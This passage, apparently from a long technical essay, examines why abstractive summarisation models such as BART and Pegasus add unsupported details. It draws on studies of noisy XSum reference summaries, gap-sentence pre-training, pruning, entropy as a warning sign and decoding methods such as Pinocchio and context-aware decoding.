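Even so, the classifier found fewer errors in the model's summaries than in ordinary BART's. ROUGE scores were similar, and according to Goyal and colleagues the model did no more copying. Filtering out whole summaries by their average loss gave no improvement on XSum. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a 20-word summary typically contains only three or four wrong words, too few to stand out in the average.

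Flores and Cohan found that unsupported content doesn't always have a higher loss. After one pass through XSum, references with unsupported names, dates or numbers had an average loss of 0.049, and clean ones 0.043. The two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them. Among the names, dates and numbers themselves, the unsupported ones had a lower average loss, at 0.95 against 1.35.

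Their starting model had already been trained on XSum, though, and had probably learned to predict those details. Together with the finding that models learn unsupported content late, this suggests that truncation has to begin before the model learns to add such content.

The test of cleaner data has the same problem. With ordinary training, 76.9 percent of XSum summaries contained a name, date or number missing from the source. Truncating whole summaries reduced this to 72.6 percent. Removing every training example with an unsupported detail, 46 percent of the data, reduced it only to 69.3 percent. This small reduction doesn't rule out the references as the cause, because the model had already learned from the uncleaned ones.

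### Changing only the examples

Stronger evidence comes from large language models, which can pick up a summarising style from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) tested Instruct Davinci, an early GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, with and without five articles and their reference summaries in the prompt. The table gives the average faithfulness scores of its summaries, where 1 means that annotators found every summary faithful.

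| What the annotators judged | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Pegasus, trained on the dataset | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| The reference summaries | 0.37 | 0.84 |

Giving the model five XSum references caused a fifth of its summaries to become unfaithful, while giving it five from CNN/Daily Mail made almost no difference. This is probably the clearest evidence that the references matter, because the model and the articles stayed the same. The two Pegasus scores also suggest that references matter, but there the articles differ too.

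In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) edited the reference summaries used to train a model. Doctors had written these summaries for patients leaving hospital, and each was paired with a short account of the patient's stay. The doctors knew more than the account contained, and two medical annotators found 286 unsupported items in 100 of the summaries. The researchers removed or replaced these items, then trained one copy of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones.

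On 20 new cases, the model copy trained on the original summaries produced 2.60 hallucinations per summary, close to the doctors' 2.86. The copy trained on cleaned summaries produced 1.55 and left out about as many key facts. GPT-4 produced 0.70 when its prompt included five original summaries as examples and 0.40 when it included five cleaned ones, but it produced only 0.45 with no examples. The counts varied widely from case to case, so 20 cases are too few to establish the exact size of the effect.

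### Errors that the references don't explain

The second Llama model was trained on summaries in which no hallucinations were marked, but it still produced about 60 percent as many hallucinations as the first. Cleaning the references reduced unsupported additions from 49 to 27 across the 20 cases, but statements that contradicted the source went from three to four. The numbers are small but fit what Maynez and colleagues found on XSum.

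In their count, the models made extrinsic errors no more often than the journalists, so imitation could account for all of the models' extrinsic errors. (Decoding probably also suppresses details that only a minority of references include, which could offset the increase over the journalists that the toy case might suggest.) Imitation explains intrinsic errors less well, because the models made them more than twice as often as the journalists, whose rate of 7.4 percent includes correct inferences such as "President Obama".

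Decoding probably did not raise the rate of intrinsic errors from 7.4 percent to 17 percent or more. It favours likelier options, which makes rare habits rarer, so it should have reduced these errors if imitation were their only source. Maynez and colleagues attribute the additional errors to the models' poor understanding of the document as a whole.

BART's summary of the Graham transfer has him joining Cheltenham "on loan until the end of the season", but according to the article he signed a two-year contract. The article included the contract terms, so the model didn't need to supply missing information. Unfaithful references therefore can't fully explain the error, though they may have contributed, because training on many of them rewards a model less for relying on the source.

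Small models also hallucinate often without training on a dataset's reference summaries. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) prompted four open models for summaries and used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported parts. GPT-4o marked unsupported parts in 70 percent of Llama 3.2 1B's summaries of XSum articles and 64 percent of its summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 25 and 17 percent. Both models summarised the same articles without training on the references, so the difference must come from the models.

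*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether datasets or models cause hallucinations in a related task, conversation based on a supplied text. More than 60 percent of the human responses in the standard datasets contained hallucinations, and models trained on them hallucinated even more.

### Instruction tuning and preference training

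Most people who ask for a summary in 2026 use a large language model that has been through two further kinds of training. In one of them, instruction tuning, the model learns from example answers, usually with the same log loss, so unsupported content in those answers should have the same effect as in XSum's references. Most recent research tests the related question of what happens when the answers contain facts about the world that the model doesn't already know.

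*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which such training increased hallucination in both short answers and longer texts. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models may learn these unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones and, after learning them, make more mistakes about things they knew before. Goyal and colleagues saw similarly slow learning with unsupported words.

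The extra errors may instead come from forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes them to new facts interfering with the model's record of old ones. Freezing some of the parameters reduced the errors when the model did not need to learn new facts. Forgetting should matter less in summarisation, because the facts are in the source.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a mechanism that could matter more. Training on unknown facts made models attend less to the key names in a question. If a summariser similarly attended less to its source, intrinsic errors would increase too. However, the experiments used questions rather than summaries.

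Huang and colleagues worked on summaries directly and added the term that the ordinary loss lacks. They trained their four models on summaries that GPT-4o had passed as clean, using the log loss, and on unfaithful ones with a separate penalty for each token t that it had marked as unsupported:

−log(1 − p_θ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x))

The penalty is near zero when the model gives the unsupported token little probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. They also tried reversing the sign of the log loss on those tokens. That version keeps rewarding the model for lowering an already tiny probability, and it destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text unless its weight was very small.

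Adding the new penalty to training on the clean summaries raised Llama 3.1 8B's consistency score on a set of chat dialogues from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5. GPT-4o produced both the scores and the training labels, so the model may partly have learned GPT-4o's preferences. A separate automatic measure also improved, from 0.900 to 0.918. Both gains are modest, but they show that penalising unfaithful examples can improve on training with faithful ones alone.

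The effect on hallucination of preference training, in which people or other models choose between answers, is less clear. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes it as still debated, and Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with preference training. The effect probably depends on whether the judges check the source and penalise details it doesn't support. A judge who prefers the fuller of two summaries without checking would reward a plausible first name, just as the log loss does.

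## What does Pegasus's pre-training contribute?

Unsupported details in reference summaries don't explain all of a model's errors. Most models first learn a great deal from pre-training, which uses far more text than any collection of summaries contains. Fine-tuning on reference summaries then adapts what they have learned. Pegasus, a sequence-to-sequence model that Google researchers published in 2020, is a useful case because its designers made the pre-training task as much like summarisation as they could.

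### Gap-sentence generation

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *PEGASUS*, call the task gap-sentence generation. It turns any document into a training example in four steps:

1. A program scores every sentence by its ROUGE-1 overlap with the rest of the document.
2. It removes the highest-scoring sentences and leaves a marker in each gap.
3. It joins the removed sentences into one text, which stands in for a summary.
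4. The model learns to write that text from what remains of the document.

For a sentence xᵢ in a document D, the score is

sᵢ = ROUGE-1(xᵢ, D without xᵢ)

Sentences that score highly share many words with the rest of the document, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as the most important. Pre-training needs no human-written summaries, so the researchers could use 350 million web pages or 1.5 billion news articles. After fine-tuning on XSum, a small version of Pegasus reached a ROUGE-1 score of 39.8, compared with 30.8 for the same network without pre-training.

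The invented story about the Mill Road swimming pool has four sentences, few enough to score by hand.

| Sentence | Words it shares with the other three | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road swimming pool. | the, the, to, pool | 18.6 |
| An officer told members that repairs to the roof would have cost £2 million. | the, to | 9.3 |
| A petition against the closure gathered 4,000 signatures. | the | 4.7 |
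| The pool will shut at the end of March. | the, the, pool | 14.0 |

Each score is twice the number of shared words divided by 43, the number of words in the whole story. The divisor is the same for every sentence, so the ranking depends only on how many words a sentence shares, which favours long sentences.

If the program removes one sentence, it removes the first. The model then has to write "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road swimming pool" from the other three. The model can infer from them that a pool is closing, and the mentions of an officer and members suggest a council. They don't give the day or the name of the road, but the log loss still penalises the model for giving "Tuesday" or "Mill" a low probability. Over many such documents, the model can reduce its loss by learning when councils usually vote and what pools are usually called. Pre-training therefore rewards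 plausible guesses, just as fine-tuning did with the first name of the rugby player Lam.

In Google's announcement of the model, Liu and Zhao (2020) acknowledge that the task "may seem impossible, even for people", and they did not expect the model to solve it perfectly. They argue that the difficulty encourages the model to learn "general facts about the world" and to draw together information from the whole document. Knowing such facts can help a model interpret its source, but the model also draws on them when it adds names and dates that the source lacks.

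An XSum article is a document with its opening sentence missing, so Pegasus's pre-training is close to the XSum task even though it comes before any fine-tuning on XSum data. Zhang and colleagues found that Pegasus had a ROUGE-1 score of 19.4 after fine-tuning on ten XSum pairs and 39.1 after fine-tuning on 100. A model can't learn much about British news from a hundred pairs, so most of the ability to write a missing opening sentence probably came from pre-training.

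A few true additions could be memories of the BBC's original sentence, seen in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues found that, for 15 to 20 percent of XSum's test articles, a web page in the pre-training data contained all or most of the reference's word pairs. However, leaving out those articles changed the ROUGE scores by no more than 1 percent. The researchers also checked the closest matches and found that the model's summaries were very different from the BBC's, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain much.

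Other kinds of pre-training also require guessing. A language model trained to predict the next word of ordinary text must constantly predict words that the earlier text doesn't determine. Pegasus, however, guesses while generating sentences that resemble a summary of its input.

### How much of the document is missing

Zhang and colleagues tested the small version of Pegasus with between 15 and 75 percent of the sentences removed. Removing 30 percent worked best for XSum and 15 percent for CNN/Daily Mail. Results were worst at 75 percent, where little context remained. They compared results by ROUGE and did not measure faithfulness.

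For the full-size model, which has 568 million parameters, the program selected 45 percent of the sentences as targets. It removed most of these from the input (36 percent of all sentences) and left the rest (9 percent) in place. Zhang and colleagues did this to encourage copying, which helps on datasets whose references stay close to the source.

A later version of Pegasus selected a random share of the sentences, between 15 and 45 percent, and added some noise to the importance scores. The paper's list of changes doesn't mention the selected sentences that were left in place, so the later version presumably still left some in place.

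The full-size model therefore learned to copy an important sentence if the input contained it, and to write a likely one if the input didn't.

### Counting frigates

Liu and Zhao demonstrate the fine-tuned model on an XSum article about decommissioned warships in Portsmouth Harbour. The article names HMS Cumberland, HMS Campbeltown, HMS Chatham and HMS Cornwall but does not give the number of ships. The model's summary refers to "four Royal Navy frigates". An extractive summariser could not have written that phrase, because "four" does not appear in the article.

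Liu and Zhao tested whether the model had really counted the ships by changing the list of names and leaving the rest of the article alone. They removed some ships and added others called HMS Google and HMS Alphabet. The model gave the right number for two, three, four and five ships, but for six it wrote "seven". Liu and Zhao describe this as a rudimentary counting ability that nobody had programmed into the model.

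They discuss only the numbers. Checking the rest of each summary against the article gives a less favourable picture.

| Ships named | What the summary claims | What the article supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The frigates are "set to be sold as scrap" and "unlikely to be preserved" | The number is right, but the government had not decided on scrapping |
| 3 | "No proposals have been submitted to preserve three Royal Navy frigates" | The number and the claim are right |
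| 4 | The same claim about four frigates | The number and the claim are right |
| 5 | "No bids have been submitted for the sale of five Royal Navy frigates" | The number is right, but the claim about bids is not |
| 6 | "Seven Royal Navy frigates are set to be put up for sale" | The number is wrong, and the sale had already begun |

All five summaries add "Royal Navy", which isn't in the article. The addition is true of the real ships, and a reader who knows what "HMS" stands for could infer it. It is the same sort of helpful expansion as "President Obama".

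"No bids have been submitted" is a more serious error. According to the article, nobody had proposed to *preserve* the ships, but interested buyers were finalising their bids, and a Ministry of Defence spokeswoman refused to comment on "the number or nature of the bids received". The model turned a lack of proposals to preserve the ships into a lack of any bids, which makes this an intrinsic error. It also attributes the claim to the BBC, with the words "the BBC understands".

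The only difference between the four-ship and five-ship articles is the name HMS Google. The name has no bearing on whether anyone had made a bid, but adding it turned a supported claim into an unsupported one. Liu and Zhao's example shows both the appeal of abstractive summaries and how easily they go wrong. The example can't show which stage of training was responsible, since the model had been through both.

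Human raters either did not notice a general problem or did not penalise it. Zhang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate summaries of 100 XSum articles from 1 to 5. Pegasus and the BBC's journalists both averaged 3.0, while a smaller model without pre-training averaged 2.0. The workers could read the article, but their instructions asked about general quality and did not mention unsupported claims. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues later asked annotators to judge faithfulness specifically, and those annotators were much less favourable.

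### Choosing better sentences to remove

Removing sentences that the rest of the document doesn't support may teach a model to guess, so Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, tested removing supported ones instead. They illustrate the problem with a document about a fire in Seattle that has one sentence about a fire in Denver. The original method selects the Denver sentence because it shares the most words with the others, so the model has to write about Denver after reading only about Seattle.

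They changed the selection score to

sᵢ = ROUGE-1(xᵢ, D without xᵢ) + FactCC(xᵢ, D without xᵢ)

FactCC classifies a sentence as consistent with a text (1) or not (0). The Denver sentence gets 0, and a sentence about Seattle now ranks above it. To save computing time, the program applied FactCC only to the five sentences with the highest ROUGE scores. Wan and Bansal also used one target sentence per document instead of 30 percent of the sentences, because they expected more targets to bring in more unsupported content.

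The new score can only rank the sentences already in a document. Writers mostly avoid repeating themselves, so few sentences follow entirely from the rest of the text. None of the four in the swimming pool story does. So the revised task should contain fewer impossible targets, but it will still contain some.

To test pre-training on its own, Wan and Bansal gave XSum articles to two models that had not been fine-tuned. One had been pre-trained with the original selection score and the other with the new one. They put the marker for a missing sentence at the start of each article, where the BBC's opening sentence had been. They then repeated the comparison after ordinary fine-tuning, and again after fine-tuning with extra measures against hallucination. A classifier that had not been used to select sentences estimated how many summary sentences contained errors.

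| Stage | Errors, original selection (%) | Errors, new selection (%) | FactCC score, original selection | FactCC score, new selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 43.6 | 38.9 | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 60.0 | 59.3 | 24.1 | 24.9 |
| After fine-tuning with extra measures | 39.4 | 38.7 | 32.4 | 34.3 |

The first row is the best evidence that the pre-training task matters. The new selection method reduced errors by almost five percentage points before either model had been trained on reference summaries. The gain on FactCC is larger, but the new method also used FactCC to choose the training sentences, so a model could raise its FactCC score by learning what that classifier rates highly.

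The first row also suggests that pre-training alone can lead a model to produce unsupported content. With the original selection, the classifier flagged errors in 44 percent of the sentences, although the model had not yet been trained on XSum references, from which it could learn to add details. Classifiers make mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Ordinary fine-tuning on XSum then raised both models' error rates to about 60 percent and nearly eliminated the difference between them, so it easily overwrote whatever had been learned from the better targets. In a test with few examples, the model with the original selection began to deteriorate after only ten.

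The extra measures worked almost equally well with either kind of pre-training. The most effective one deleted or replaced names, dates and numbers in the reference summaries that had no match in the source, which affected about three-quarters of XSum's training pairs. Together, the new pre-training and the extra measures cut errors from 60.0 to 38.7 percent, a drop of 21.4 points before rounding. Without the new pre-training, the extra measures cut errors by 20.6 points.

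In the human evaluation, crowd workers judged 39.7 percent of the finished FactPegasus model's summaries factual, compared with 27.3 percent for the retrained Pegasus and 24.7 percent for BART. They found FactPegasus and Pegasus about equally informative. The improvement is substantial, though the workers still did not judge most FactPegasus summaries factual. They rated only the finished version of FactPegasus, which had both the new pre-training and the extra measures, so their ratings don't separate the effects of the two. Judging by the automatic scores, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning.

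None of Wan and Bansal's experiments isolates the effect of using one target sentence. Their new selection method may also have reduced errors before fine-tuning partly by making the model copy more. They tested the finished model on Gigaword headlines and found that extra copying did not account for all of its improvement, but that test doesn't cover pre-training alone.

The experiments also do not establish that gap-sentence generation causes more hallucination than other pre-training tasks. BART was pre-trained to restore short stretches of deleted text, and after ordinary fine-tuning on XSum its error rate was 60.7 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for Pegasus. The comparison is rough because the two models had different pre-training data, but it gives no reason to think that Pegasus's task is unusually harmful.

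### Why one Pegasus model scored 99.9 percent

A more recent result seems to contradict all this. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 small language models and two specialised summarisers on 2,000 news articles. It measured factual consistency with a version of HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detector. Pegasus-large came first with 99.9 percent, meaning HHEM rejected two of its 2,000 summaries. The best of the small language models, Phi-3-Mini, scored 96.7 percent.

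Xu and colleagues list Pegasus-large as fine-tuned for summarisation, but it almost certainly was not. They took all their models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's documentation, every Pegasus model there is fine-tuned except pegasus-large, from which the others derive.

The scores support the documentation. Hugging Face's *Pegasus Models* gives pegasus-large a ROUGE-1 score of 17.4 on XSum, compared with 47.6 for the fine-tuned version. The pegasus-large score is close to the 16.3 from copying the first sentence of each XSum source. The pegasus-large outputs also average 77 tokens, far longer than XSum's one-sentence references. A Pegasus model fine-tuned on XSum would have been very unlikely to pass on 99.6 percent of XSum articles, as this one did.

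Xu and colleagues attribute the result to copying. They report that the model "often copies sentences from the original text" and sometimes misses key information, but they give no figure for how often it copies. In a forum post titled *PEGASUS extracting from input instead of abstrative summarization*, a user describes the same behaviour and asks why a model pre-trained to write missing sentences should only copy existing ones.

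Pegasus's pre-training probably taught it to copy when its input has no gaps or markers, as is the case with a news article submitted for summarisation. Zhang and colleagues left a fifth of the target sentences in the pre-training input, where the model could correctly copy them, and replaced the rest with markers. When Wan and Bansal put a marker at the front of each article, their version of Pegasus wrote a sentence to fill the gap, often with errors.

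Pegasus-large therefore scored 99.9 percent while behaving much like an extractive summariser, and a consistency detector should pass copied sentences even when they are poorly chosen. On BertScore, which compares the meaning of a summary with that of a reference, Pegasus-large scored 62.1 and the best small language model 74.4. Brio, the other specialised summariser in the test, is a better guide to fine-tuned models, and it scored 94.3 percent for consistency.

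### Pegasus in Google Docs

*Auto-generated Summaries in Google Docs* (Saleh and Kannan, 2022) describes how Google adapted Pegasus to suggest summaries of documents. The main changes were to the fine-tuning data, the network and how the product offered its summaries. The paper reports no change to the pre-training task.

The first fine-tuning collection combined many kinds of document and summary, including long academic abstracts and brief executive summaries, and the model struggled to learn a consistent relationship between documents and summaries. Saleh and Kannan's team cleaned and filtered the collection, which made it smaller but produced a better model. Pegasus suited this approach because it needs relatively few examples, sometimes only 1,000. The team selected for consistent style, but Saleh and Kannan don't say whether they checked that each document supported its summary.

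The team also trained a smaller model to imitate Pegasus, with a Transformer encoder but a recurrent decoder. A Transformer decoder processes every token it has already generated before producing the next, which becomes slow in longer summaries. A recurrent decoder avoids this step. Saleh and Kannan report that the smaller model ran faster and used less memory, with quality on a par with the original.

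The product suggests one or two sentences, and only for documents where the model is most confident. Confidence is an imperfect safeguard against unsupported details. The document's writer is probably a better one, because they can accept, edit or ignore the suggestion. Someone who wrote that a council voted on Wednesday is likely to notice if the summary says Tuesday.

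## Why does the model choose a plausible word over a supported one?

Training gives a model strong expectations about which words follow which. When it writes a summary, both these expectations and the source influence its choice of words. The two usually agree, but *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case where they don't. The researchers gave LLaMA, an early open language model from Meta, a text stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. It answered "Two", which had been correct until December 2022. The paper attributes the error partly to outdated training data.

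### When the source is silent

King and colleagues argue that when an article leaves out an expected detail, the model can fall back on what they call the background distribution, the details most common in summaries of that kind. For example, BART called the striker Brian Graham a midfielder. The model can also follow a chance association from training, which would explain why BART sometimes gave players rarer positions that their articles didn't support.

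If BART falls back on common details, its summaries should contain too many common phrases. King and colleagues compared the phrases in BART's XSum summaries with those in the journalists' summaries and found that BART overused the common ones. This is only a correlation, because beam search favours probable wording whether or not the source supports it, so perfectly faithful summaries could show the same pattern.

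Wrong numbers are especially hard for a reader to notice. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) describes an article about a volcanic eruption that mentions "more than a dozen" deaths in a 2014 eruption. The machine summary reports at least 11 dead and at least 20 injured in the new one. About 55 percent of XSum's examples have a quantity in the reference summary, but the summary's quantities also appear in the article in fewer than 16 percent of the test examples. As with first names, training on summaries whose quantities are missing from the article rewards guessing.

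*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) tests whether a summariser's prediction for the next word changes when the source article is removed. It compares the prediction with those of two models that aren't given the article: the same summariser, and a language model that wasn't fine-tuned on summaries. On XSum, some word pairs came from patterns learned in fine-tuning, and these pairs were much more common in XSum's training summaries than in CNN/Daily Mail's. On CNN/Daily Mail, more predictions matched those of the untuned language model, which had probably memorised some of the articles and their summaries. Removing the source is an experiment, so it gives better evidence than counting phrases, but it can't show that a word is wrong, because a predictable word may also be true.

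### Blocking words that lack support

King and colleagues turned their explanation into a decoding method, Pinocchio, which changes beam search but not the model. Before accepting a word, the program runs eight checks, of which the word needs to pass only one. Some test whether the model is confident, others whether the word resembles the parts of the source that the model is attending to, and the rest whether the word is so common that it is unlikely to be a hallucination. If every leading candidate fails, the program deletes the last word of each partial summary and tries a different continuation. If this happens repeatedly and the model remains uncertain, the program gives no summary.

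In one example, police had described some tablets as "as yet unidentified" and warned of "potential dangers". BART wrote that they were ecstasy tablets and that police had called them "potentially lethal". With Pinocchio, BART called the drug "unidentified".

Annotators judged 81 of BART's 282 XSum summaries (28.7 percent) fully consistent with the source, compared with 89 of Pinocchio's 211 (42.2 percent). The number with some inconsistency fell from 201 to 122, partly because Pinocchio gave no summary for a quarter of the articles. When it did write one, annotators found it more consistent than BART's in 24 percent of cases and less consistent in 13 percent. Fluency fell slightly, from 4.79 to 4.65 out of 5. On CNN/Daily Mail, whose reference summaries stay close to the source, Pinocchio rarely intervened and ROUGE scores didn't change.

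Because the model stayed the same, these results show that blocking suspect words reduces inconsistency, but not which checks were responsible for the reduction. King and colleagues also set the thresholds by looking at about 20 examples per dataset, and in early tests the settings that suited BART did not work for Pegasus.

### When the source gives the answer

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, tested what happens when the source states a detail plainly, so the model doesn't need to guess it. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, which state the person's nationality, and changed only the name, replacing it with that of someone from another country. They counted how often the summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text.

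BART, fine-tuned on XSum, summarised a biography of the French sprinter Antoine Richard in which his name had been replaced with Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described a French champion, but BART wrote that Tsukahara was "born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The biography mentions neither his birthplace nor his parents.

Ladhak and colleagues also measured how strongly each model associated names with countries before any fine-tuning, by prompting it to complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of".

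| Origin of the new name | BART summaries with the wrong nationality (%) | BART's correct guesses from the name alone (%) | Pegasus summaries with the wrong nationality (%) | Pegasus's correct guesses from the name alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8 | 14.3 | 0.6 | 12.3 |
| Europe | 13.1 | 54.5 | 1.4 | 18.5 |
| Asia | 27.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 | 44.0 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 35.3 | 1.6 | 15.7 |

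The name-swapping experiment shows that a name can cause a model to contradict its source, but the evidence linking this error to pre-training is correlational. Across the countries studied, the better a model guessed a nationality from names, the more often it tended to insert that nationality wrongly, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 for both models. The pattern has exceptions, as BART guessed over a third of African nationalities correctly but rarely inserted them.

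Memorised biographies probably don't explain these errors, because BART also made them with names from outside Wikipedia. It gave the wrong nationality in 26 percent of summaries for Chinese names and 32 percent for Vietnamese names, compared with 4 percent for German names and 2 percent for French names. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that some names may be easier to link to a nationality, for instance because Vietnamese is associated mainly with one country while Swahili is spoken in several.

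Pegasus's lower rates have at least two possible causes. It associates names with countries less strongly than BART, and it copies more, in stretches averaging 8.5 tokens compared with BART's 2.0. Error rates can also fall without more copying. When fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of parameters added to BART, the overall error rate fell from 12.9 to 6.7 percent, even though this version copied slightly less. Fine-tuning on CNN/Daily Mail or the *New York Times* also reduced the errors. In every case, the same nationalities remained the most affected. The associations therefore seem to come from pre-training, with fine-tuning controlling how often they appear in summaries.

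*Bias in News Summarization* (2023) reports that gender bias in summaries, where it occurs, is also often linked to hallucination. *AdvSumm* (2025) reduced the nationality errors for Asian countries with adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs altered to provoke mistakes, but results for a few pairs of countries got slightly worse.

### Removing half of a model's weights

If stored knowledge competes with the source, a model with less of it might hallucinate less. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) offers some support for this. Pruning sets many of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero so that it takes less computation to run. The researchers pruned half the weights in each of five language models and compared summaries from before and after. By automatic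 measures, the risk of hallucination was lower after pruning in nearly every comparison.

For two of the models, annotators also compared the summaries of 100 news articles. The table gives the number of articles for which they judged each version worse, leaving out ties.

| Which summary was worse for | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
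| Hallucinations | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Omitting important information | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The difference in hallucinations is large for Llama 2 but too small to mean much for Mistral. Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored facts, making a model rely on the source. As they pruned more weights, the summaries' overlap with the source tended to rise and the measured hallucination risk fell. The correlation between word-pair overlap and risk ranged from −0.77 to −0.97.

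I would not read much into correlations that strong when they come from only a few levels of pruning.

Any two quantities that change steadily with pruning will correlate, whether or not one affects the other. In the Llama 2 models, overlap fell until about 30 percent of the weights had been pruned, but the measured risk was already falling by then, so copying can't explain the whole effect.

The annotators' other answers suggest that the pruned model's summaries contained fewer hallucinations because they omitted more and repeated themselves, and so made fewer separate claims that could be wrong. Two of the three automatic measures also rely on entailment tests, which copied text passes easily. The experiment does show that pruning reduced hallucination in Llama 2 7B. Showing that lost knowledge was the reason would require checking whether the pruned model had forgotten the particular facts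 that the unpruned model wrongly added.

### Uncertainty as a warning sign

A model that is guessing ought to spread its probability over several words. Entropy measures this spread:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. With only two options at 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible for two. At 0.7 and 0.3 it is 0.61, and at 0.99 and 0.01 only 0.06.

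Entropy can be high even when the source contains the answer. A model summarising the swimming pool story might divide its probability between "close" and "shut", and both would be faithful. A low-entropy choice can also be unsupported, since BART always gave a first name to anyone the article called "Mr".

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, measured the connection between uncertainty and hallucination in two related tasks, captioning images and describing tables. In captions, when entropy was 0.8 or less, three of the four models produced no wrong verbs and the fourth got 3 percent wrong. When entropy was above 4, the models got between 22 and 44 percent wrong. For tables, annotators found 99 percent of the least uncertain sentences faithful and 41 percent of the most uncertain. The most uncertain sentences were also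 much less fluent, so entropy seems to signal difficulty in general.

Xiao and Wang also separated two sources of uncertainty by training several copies of a model. Suppose three copies each give three words a probability of a third. The copies agree, and the even split may just mean that the words are equally good. If each copy instead gives 0.98 to a different word, the average is still a third for each word and its entropy is the same, but the copies disagree because training hasn't settled the answer. This disagreement correlated more strongly with hallucination than the first kind of uncertainty did in all four captioning models, though the correlations were weak, at 0.27 to 0.36.

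For summaries, the evidence comes from van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They ran two models over the 500 XSum references that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked. In one model, entropy averaged 3.11 at the first token of a hallucination and 2.39 at supported tokens. In the other, the figures were 4.20 and 3.81. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which model is which.)

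After the first token, entropy fell back to about the level of supported text. A model that has just written a false first name may give the next word a high probability, because the false name now helps determine that word. A warning based on entropy therefore has to come at the first token. These results are also correlations, measured on sentences that journalists wrote. They show where the models were uncertain about the journalists' next word, which may not be where the models would make errors in their own summaries.

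### Subtracting the plausible word's advantage

Van der Poel and colleagues used entropy to decide when to change the decoding rule. Normally, beam search scores a word by its log-probability given the source and the words so far. When entropy reaches a threshold, their rule becomes

score(y) = log p(y | source, words so far) − λ log p(y | words so far)

The second probability comes from a language model that isn't given the source, and λ sets its weight. Words that would be likely in any summary lose their advantage over words that are likely only because of the source.

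Here is the rule applied to "Cheltenham Town have signed Hibernian …", with invented probabilities and λ set to 0.5. The article supports the word "player" but doesn't give the player's position.

| Candidate | Probability with the source | Probability without it | Ordinary score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| midfielder | 0.30 | 0.25 | −1.20 | −0.51 |
| player | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.61 | −0.11 |

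Ordinary decoding picks "midfielder", but the new rule picks "player" once λ exceeds 0.25. Van der Poel and colleagues chose a λ of 0.13 for an older Transformer and 0.66 for BART, so with these probabilities only the BART setting would correct the error.

The rule can also promote nonsense. A word with a probability of one in a thousand with the source and one in ten million without it would score 1.15, higher than both candidates. This is one reason to apply the rule only when the model is uncertain.

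The results were modest. BART's ROUGE-L score stayed at 0.372. One automatic measure of faithfulness rose from 0.126 to 0.128, and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. The researchers trust the first more because its classifier was trained for XSum, but they did not have anyone read the summaries. In their example, about a drunk driver who killed a motorcyclist, the rule led BART to add correctly that he was a "drink-driver", but it led the older model to write incorrectly that the crash "killed a couple".

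### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues apply a similar subtraction at every word and use the same language model for both probabilities. Their method, context-aware decoding, chooses the next token from

softmax[(1 + α) × score with the source − α × score without it]

where the scores are the model's raw outputs before softmax. With α at 0.5, their setting for summaries, it ranks words exactly as the previous rule would with λ at one-third. That would be enough to put "player" ahead of "midfielder".

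For example, when the model summarised an article about the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally with ordinary decoding, it called him "Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, neither of which was in the article. With context-aware decoding, it called him "Actor Lally" and named two of the series that the article lists.

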